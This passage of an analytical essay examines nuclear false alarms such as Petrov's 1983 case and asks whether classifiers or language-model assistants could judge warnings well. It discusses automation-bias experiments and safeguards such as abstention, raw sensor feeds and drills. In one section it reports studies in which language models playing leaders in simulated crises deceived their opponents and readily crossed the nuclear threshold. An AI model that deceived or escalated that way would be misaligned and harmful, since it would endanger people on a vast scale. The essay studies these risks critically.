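The absence of a nuclear war also doesn't prove much. At 95% confidence, four serious alarms without a launch are compatible with each having had a chance of just over 50% of leading to one. The true chance was surely much lower, but the evidence for that comes almost entirely from what historians know about the procedures. The count itself may be biased, since a nuclear war might have left few historians to record the alarm that caused it.

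A Soviet incident from the mid-1970s offers better evidence for human judgement. Podvig describes a technical fault that sent an order to go on combat alert to the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the land-based missiles. About 30 command centres received the order, from the central command post down to the divisions. Only one, at a division, obeyed it. Officers at the others recognised the order as a mistake and did not follow the standard procedure.

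Petrov told the BBC that his colleagues were professional soldiers, trained to obey, and that any of them would have raised the alarm in 1983, though nine years before that interview he had told Libak that it was difficult to know. The response to the alert order suggests he underestimated them, because professional soldiers presumably ran most of those 30 centres, and nearly all of them disobeyed.

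It is unclear how the officers recognised the mistake. If they telephoned one another, the 29 refusals might reflect only a few independent judgements. The selection problem applies here too, since the same officers might have disbelieved a genuine order. In a large organisation, the most obedient unit matters as much as the typical one. If each of 30 centres had an independent 1 in 30 chance of obeying a mistaken order, the chance that at least one would obey is 64%.

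### Reasons as inputs, priors and rules

Designers can put a reason for doubt into a classifier as an input supplied with each event, as a prior that sets the odds before any evidence, or as a rule that overrides the learned score.

Corroborating evidence works best when the classifier receives it as an input. In the replay of 1979, for example, sensor status let the fusion classifier reject the alarm. But a classifier cannot use a source its designers did not plan for. According to the BBC, the visual operators of 1983 were only a support service, and the protocol required the duty officer to decide from the computer readouts. A fusion classifier built to that protocol would have had no input for the visual check, whereas Petrov could still listen to the operators or telephone someone the protocol did not include.

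A classifier can learn from simulated attacks which patterns are implausible, or the designers can write rules against them. But a score for how unusual a pattern is does not explain what produced the pattern. The officers on 3 June could ask what might cause such numbers, and a faulty computer was a good answer. They could also notice that none of the 220 missiles shown as landed had exploded, which was strong evidence of a false alarm and would not appear in a table of missile counts.

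Designers could encode strategic sense as a fixed rule or as a prior probability of attack. Chatham House suggests that they could program the number of missiles into a warning algorithm, but doubts that programmers can foresee every possible outcome. An enemy can also learn a fixed rule. A prior is more flexible, because a low missile count would reduce the estimated odds of an attack without ruling one out. But somebody has to choose the prior's value, and in 1983 that would have been a Soviet institution whose leaders feared a first strike. Petrov could privately disagree with them, whereas a classifier would have applied the official figure at every post.

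A fusion classifier trained on simulations might even learn Petrov's argument by accident. If every simulated attack in its training data contained hundreds of missiles, it could learn to give a low score to five, and would then have rejected the 1983 alarm for roughly the right reason. But nobody would have decided that small attacks should be treated as false alarms, or checked the exceptions, and the designers might not know it had learned this rule.

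Of the skeptics' reasons, distrust of the warning system is the hardest to build into a machine. In principle, a machine could represent it as a prior for how often the system fails, estimated from a log of past faults. The Oko satellites had been in full service for only nine months, so the log would have been short. The organisation that built the system would also have had to program in doubts about its own product.

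Petrov's suspicion of the perfect reliability reading is more unusual, because he treated very high confidence as evidence of a fault. If a real missile passes each of 28 independent checks 95% of the time, it passes all of them only 24% of the time. If a software fault or an overwhelming burst of light makes every check pass at once, a perfect reading is about four times as probable under a false alarm as under a real launch. For five perfect readings in a row, the ratio would be about 1,300 if the missiles were independent, but they would share viewing conditions, so the true ratio would be much smaller.

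A classifier normally can't use this argument, because the suspicious reading is its own output. Designers would need a second program that compares each score with those genuine launches usually receive, and makes the system abstain when the score is suspiciously high. Abstaining would be the closest software equivalent of Podvig's missing line on the checklist, especially if the duty officer could see the reason for it.

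### Language models in simulated crises

Unlike the two classifiers, the briefing assistant could receive all four kinds of reason as text. It could read a fault log, a note from the visual operators and an essay on nuclear strategy, and compare them with the display. Experiments could test whether it would weigh them sensibly. Since 2024, researchers have run a number of experiments with language models in simulated crises, mostly to see which actions the models choose.

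*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) summarises the main results. Rivera and colleagues (2024) gave several models conflict scenarios and found that they tended to escalate. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in scenarios of a US–China crisis. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed significantly when the scenario changed.

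The largest experiment in the summary, Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), placed three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in simulated nuclear crises that ran to more than 300 turns. The models reasoned about what their opponents were thinking and deceived them, and each had a recognisable style of play. All three readily crossed the nuclear threshold. Payne concluded that "the nuclear taboo is no impediment to nuclear escalation", at least for these models, which newer ones have since replaced.

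These experiments have the model play a national leader choosing a move. A duty officer's assistant has to judge whether an attack is happening, and a model could be reckless in one role and careful in the other. The results may still matter for the five-missile argument, which begins with the premise that leaders do not start wars they cannot survive. A model that readily uses nuclear weapons when playing a leader might overestimate how likely real leaders are to use them, and so start with too high a prior probability of attack.

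The sensitivity to changes in the scenario is more directly worrying. Payne ran all his simulations in English, and *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* asks whether prompts in Japanese would make a model more restrained because of the language's cultural associations. More restraint might be welcome in a model that chooses moves, but any effect of language would be a defect in an assistant that assesses warnings, because the language of the prompt doesn't affect whether missiles are in flight.

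*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this research to scenarios of escalation, proliferation, non-proliferation and arms control. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gives a language model the data from one of the four false alarms, with or without the historical details.

### Why 1983 is a poor test for a language model

Such an experiment would be easy to run on the 1983 alarm, but a current model would almost certainly pass from memory, since every account of the five missiles also reports that the alarm was false.

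Changing the names would not be enough. A model could still recognise a lone officer, a handful of missiles and a warning rated as certain, even with a different country and seven missiles instead of five. It would then reject the alarm because stories like this end with a false alarm. The training text has the same selection problem as the historical record, since every historical alarm in it was false. Many attacks in fiction and war games are real, however, so the model's verdict might depend on whether the prompt reads more like history or like fiction.

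A fairer test would use pairs of invented alarms. The two cases in a pair would be identical except for one fact that ought to change the verdict, such as whether a working radar has detected the missiles by the time they should be in view. One case would be a real attack and the other a false alarm. A model that always rejects alarms, or always confirms them, would get exactly half the cases right. A model that guesses at random would get both cases in a pair right a quarter of the time, so it would get ten pairs in a row right about once in a million attempts.

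The testers should also vary details that ought not to matter, such as the language, the officer's name and the layout of the display, and check that the verdict stays the same.

The period-trained assistant avoids the problem of memory, but it would have learned from Soviet manuals and training material. These would have taught it that an American attack would be massive, which favours rejecting the alarm, but also that the Americans might attack at any time and that the duty officer must decide from the computer readouts. Petrov had written some of the centre's instructions himself and knew how far to trust them. An assistant trained to follow them would more likely have abstained or confirmed the attack.

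## Whether people would still doubt a more reliable machine

Petrov doubted the Oko satellites' alarm partly because he knew that the system was new and had faults. A more accurate machine would give its officers less reason for this kind of doubt. Critics of nuclear automation fear that the next officer in his position might simply trust the computer, as Schwartz and Horowitz report in *Out of the Loop* (2025). The argument behind this fear has four steps:

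1. People doubted the false alarms partly because they knew that warning systems failed.
2. A learned system would fail less often.
3. People trust a machine that rarely fails.
4. The errors that remain would therefore meet less doubt.

Officers' distrust of the warning system explains why they dismissed only some of the alarms, such as those of 1983 and 6 June 1980. In November 1979 and on 3 June 1980, they relied more on sensor data that showed no attack. With a more accurate machine, officers would still have such data but might be less inclined to look at them.

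### The case for better early warning

Optimists also start from step 2. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) made an early version of their case in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, writing that more advanced automation could process large amounts of data quickly and help operators tell threats from false cues, which would reduce false alarms and give leaders more time. Schwartz and Horowitz set out the current version, in which AI would also miss fewer real attacks.

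Each of these benefits could make nuclear war less likely. Preventing a false alarm means nobody has to catch it, which would be especially valuable in a crisis. A country that trusts its sensors to detect a real attack has less reason to fear a disarming first strike, and its enemy has less reason to attempt one. People already have little time to assess a warning, and hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones could leave them even less. A fusion classifier that used sensor status might have rejected the alarm of November 1979 in seconds, leaving people most of the conference's six minutes to check its result. Very few scholars would go further and let a computer launch nuclear weapons.

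This case is reasonable, but it rests on expectations about how such systems would perform. Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments tested reactions to nuclear threats, not early warning. They asked two samples of the British public (800 and about 1,060 people) and 117 members of parliament to imagine a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, Russia threatened to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervened with missiles or strike aircraft, and the researchers varied whether Putin or a computer would carry out the threat. Automating the threat raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points in the first public sample, but did not significantly change the politicians' estimates.

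The same public sample put the risk of an accidental launch about 13 points higher when a computer was in control, but the politicians' estimates showed no significant difference. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that politicians may have more faith in the testing a state would do before deploying such a system. If so, the people closest to a real decision may be less suspicious of the machine than the public is.

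A machine could plausibly learn to recognize forest fires and other common events, because designers have plenty of recordings of them. But even a perfect classifier couldn't prevent false alarms caused by faults later in the warning system, so a better machine would also change which false alarms reach the officer. In 1979, 78 conferences dealt with possible threats to North America. If a machine removed 95% of these, about four a year would remain, and if five crews shared the watch, each would face less than one a year on average. The remaining events would be the hardest for the machine to distinguish from an attack, and probably the hardest for people too. Officers might catch a smaller share of false alarms even if they trusted the machine no more than before, because they would have less practice and harder cases.

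### Experiments on trust in machines

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other evidence contradicts it. It can lead a person to act on wrong advice, such as a false report of an attack (an error of commission), or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, so that a real attack could go unnoticed (an error of omission).

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment in a military setting. It asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look at each partly hidden aircraft. They then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in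 testing.

People were somewhat more likely to change their answers when the adviser had a better reputation. People least familiar with AI changed their answers after AI advice 19% of the time, those in the middle up to 29%, and those most familiar 22%. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people with a little knowledge of AI rely on it most.

However, changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. In the practice rounds, participants identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The experiment also varied only what people heard about the adviser, so it cannot show how they would respond after years of watching a machine be right.

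A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera addresses that question more closely. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the review found significantly more automation-bias errors when a machine was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. This supports step 3 fairly directly. Horowitz and colleagues report that people using very good but imperfect automation in flight simulators also became more likely to miss problems it did not point out.

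Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of the rounds with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. Only about half of the advice was wrong, so cadets followed wrong advice about 8% of the time and the public about 18%.

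Training may explain part of the difference, but the groups also differed in their practice scores, which were 77% for the cadets and 52% for the public, and the surveys were three years apart, during which AI progressed rapidly. The difference remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores and knowledge of AI. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Relying more on a well-tested adviser is sensible, but it also fits the prediction in step 3 that the better a machine's record, the more readily trained people will accept its mistakes.

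People can also trust machines too little. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, but these figures probably exaggerate the problem. Kahn and colleagues say the AI contradicted the person's first answer in these rounds. Advice that is right half the time should contradict about half of all answers, or about 260 of the cadets' rounds, yet the analysis covers 516. It therefore seems to count cadets as rejecting correct advice even when their first answer was right and the AI agreed with it.

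Other evidence of distrust is more convincing. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz and colleagues describe research by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people preferred human forecasters even after seeing an algorithm do better. After a mistake, they also lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a human. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams that answered questions with AI help, teams missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from correct advice. Wrong advice misled them in only 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. But when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team missed correct help 64.5% of the time. A second machine is therefore an unreliable safeguard if officers can choose to believe the one that agrees with them.

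Military crews have killed people by trusting automated systems too much and by trusting them too little. In 2003, crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft over Iraq, killing three people. The crews had the final authority to fire but believed wrong signals from their automated radar. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question", according to Horowitz and colleagues. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

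Step 3 is therefore generally true, but a single well-known failure could reverse the tendency. Officers who had seen a machine report a false attack might distrust it for years, even during a real attack.

### When a better machine gives a worse result

If people doubt a better machine less, whether the overall result is safer depends on how much better the machine is. Suppose a machine confirms ten false attacks a year and the people on duty catch 99% of them. They then miss 0.1 a year, or one every ten years. A new machine confirms only five a year, but people trust it more and catch only 95%. They now miss 0.25 a year, or one every four years, which is 2.5 times as many as before.

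| False alarms a year | Share that people catch | Uncaught false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | One every 10 years |
| 5 | 99% | One every 20 years |
| 5 | 98% | One every 10 years |
| 5 | 95% | One every 4 years |
| 1 | 95% | One every 20 years |
| 0.1 | None | One every 10 years |

Halving the false alarms is an improvement only if people still catch more than 98% of those that remain. If the machine instead produced a hundred times fewer false alarms, the machine and the people together would do no worse than before even if the people believed every one. The argument for step 4 is therefore a good objection to modest improvements but not to very large ones. Because the false-alarm rate on rare and unfamiliar events is hard to measure, a government might not know how large an improvement its new machine was.

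Some loss of doubt would be justified. In the earlier example of an ordinary year, the odds that a confirmed attack is real were 1 to 1,622. Halving the false alarms raises them only to 1 to 811, so an officer whose trust matched the machine's reliability would still reject almost every alarm. In the week close to war, the odds would rise from about 3 to 1 to more than 6 to 1, and it would be reasonable to believe the machine. Officers with less doubt would also reject fewer real attacks, a benefit that the table leaves out.

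The 99% and 95% figures are invented, and nobody has measured how often duty officers catch false alarms. The cadets' error rate of about 8% suggests that a 5% error rate is plausible. But each cadet worked alone and had only a few seconds to judge an aircraft, whereas the officers of 1979 and 1980 could compare data with three other command posts by telephone.

### Abstention, raw evidence and drills

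Designers could let the machine abstain when it is unsure, so that officers have to think for themselves. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tests a similar arrangement with 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. The AI was wrong on 76 of them, so it made sense to pass them to people. When people also saw the AI's two most likely answers, their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had right. On questions it had wrong, their accuracy rose by only 5.3 points, which could be chance, and they adopted the AI's wrong answers more often than not. A machine that abstains should therefore probably not also display a tentative guess such as "attack, 55%".

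Abstention does not help with unfamiliar inputs that the machine misclassifies with high confidence. It may also make the remaining verdicts more persuasive, because an officer who knows that the machine abstains when its confidence is low may conclude that a "confirm" must be correct.

Another option is to show officers the raw sensor evidence. In 1983 a red screen displayed the words "launch" and "missile strike", although the satellite had measured only a bright light. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that the word "flash" would have made automation bias less likely. But the officer then has to work out what the flash means, which takes time and skill.

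People seem to check claims more accurately when an AI shows them evidence without its own judgement. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports experiments in which people checked factual claims with help from an AI that was not very confident about them. When people saw only the evidence and search results the AI had found, they were right 79.3% of the time on claims it had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% without help. The evidence did no harm on claims the AI had judged wrongly, where people were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% without help. When people also saw the AI's judgement, they relied on it too much, and overall accuracy did not improve.

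The machine's explanation is a poor substitute for raw evidence. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarises a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. The raw evidence should also reach the officer by a route that bypasses the machine, as SAC's satellite data did in 1980, because otherwise one fault could corrupt both the evidence and the explanation. But an officer can read only so much in a few minutes, and Slovic and Lin warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026) that AI could overwhelm decision-makers with information during a crisis.

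Commanders could also plant false alarms to keep officers in practice. Patriot crews now train on scenarios like the shootdowns of 2003. Planted errors would also make the machine's accuracy appear to vary, which the review by Lyell and Coiera suggests would keep people more alert. But a year of monthly drills would reveal little about any one officer, because someone who catches 95% of false alarms has a 54% chance of catching all twelve, and someone who catches 99% has an 89% chance. Drills need to include simulated attacks, because otherwise an officer who rejects every alarm gets a perfect score.

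Planting false alarms to test whether officers still doubt the machine risks repeating the accident of November 1979, when test data reached a live display. A separate simulator avoids that risk, but officers there know that nothing is at stake. A surprise drill in a live command post properly tests whether they would doubt an alarm, but someone at another post might act on it. Announcing the drill in advance makes it safer but removes the surprise, as it did in the satellite test of March 1980.

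Surprise drills would also give officers a new reason to reject a real attack. If commanders added twelve planted alarms a year to the 1.6 false confirmations in the earlier example, the odds that a confirmed attack is real would fall from about 1:1,600 to about 1:13,600.

### Who shapes the evidence

Governments' promises about AI and nuclear weapons mostly concern the decision to launch. In 2024, the United States and China jointly stated that AI should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons (Keating, 2026, *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*). Schwartz and Horowitz list China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not Russia, as countries that have committed to limiting AI and automation in nuclear command systems.

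Some official texts on military AI address automation bias. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges states to train personnel to reduce it. In May 2025, a provisional text from a United Nations group on autonomous weapons called for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" it. Kahn and colleagues quote both passages, neither of which mentions missile warning.

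The United States is modernising its nuclear command and communications. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) writes that the country's early-warning systems are already partly automated and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. The Nuclear Threat Initiative is less hopeful. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, it says AI is being integrated into nuclear systems without the necessary guardrails, and calls for safety reviews in every country with nuclear weapons.

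A promise that a person will decide whether to launch leaves open what evidence that person will see. Engineers choose the training data and the alarm threshold. Somebody also decides whether the screen displays "flash" or "missile strike", and which detections the machine may discard before any officer sees them. A president could have complete control of the launch decision without knowing about any of these choices.

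In 2026, false evidence nearly led to a confrontation even though people made all the decisions. American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report indicated it was carrying components related to nuclear weapons. The analyst who used AI to prepare the report had misidentified the cargo, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which relays a CNN story based on four anonymous sources. Keating adds that military planes were in the air before anyone discovered the error.

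Keating considers this a textbook case of automation bias, but that may be premature because CNN did not explain how the analyst used the AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, a wargaming expert at Stanford and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to question the source of their data. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while knowing less about where it came from.

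Soviet leaders had a related problem long before machine learning. Horowitz and colleagues describe VRYAN, a KGB computer program that compared Soviet and American strength and was meant to warn leaders when they would need to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to supply data that fitted their leaders' fears, and the program's results then reinforced those fears. The leaders controlled their own weapons, but that control did not correct the data.

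The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. For early warning, one such safeguard could require every command post to keep a sensor feed that no classifier has filtered, and give it the authority to use that feed as grounds for rejecting an alarm.
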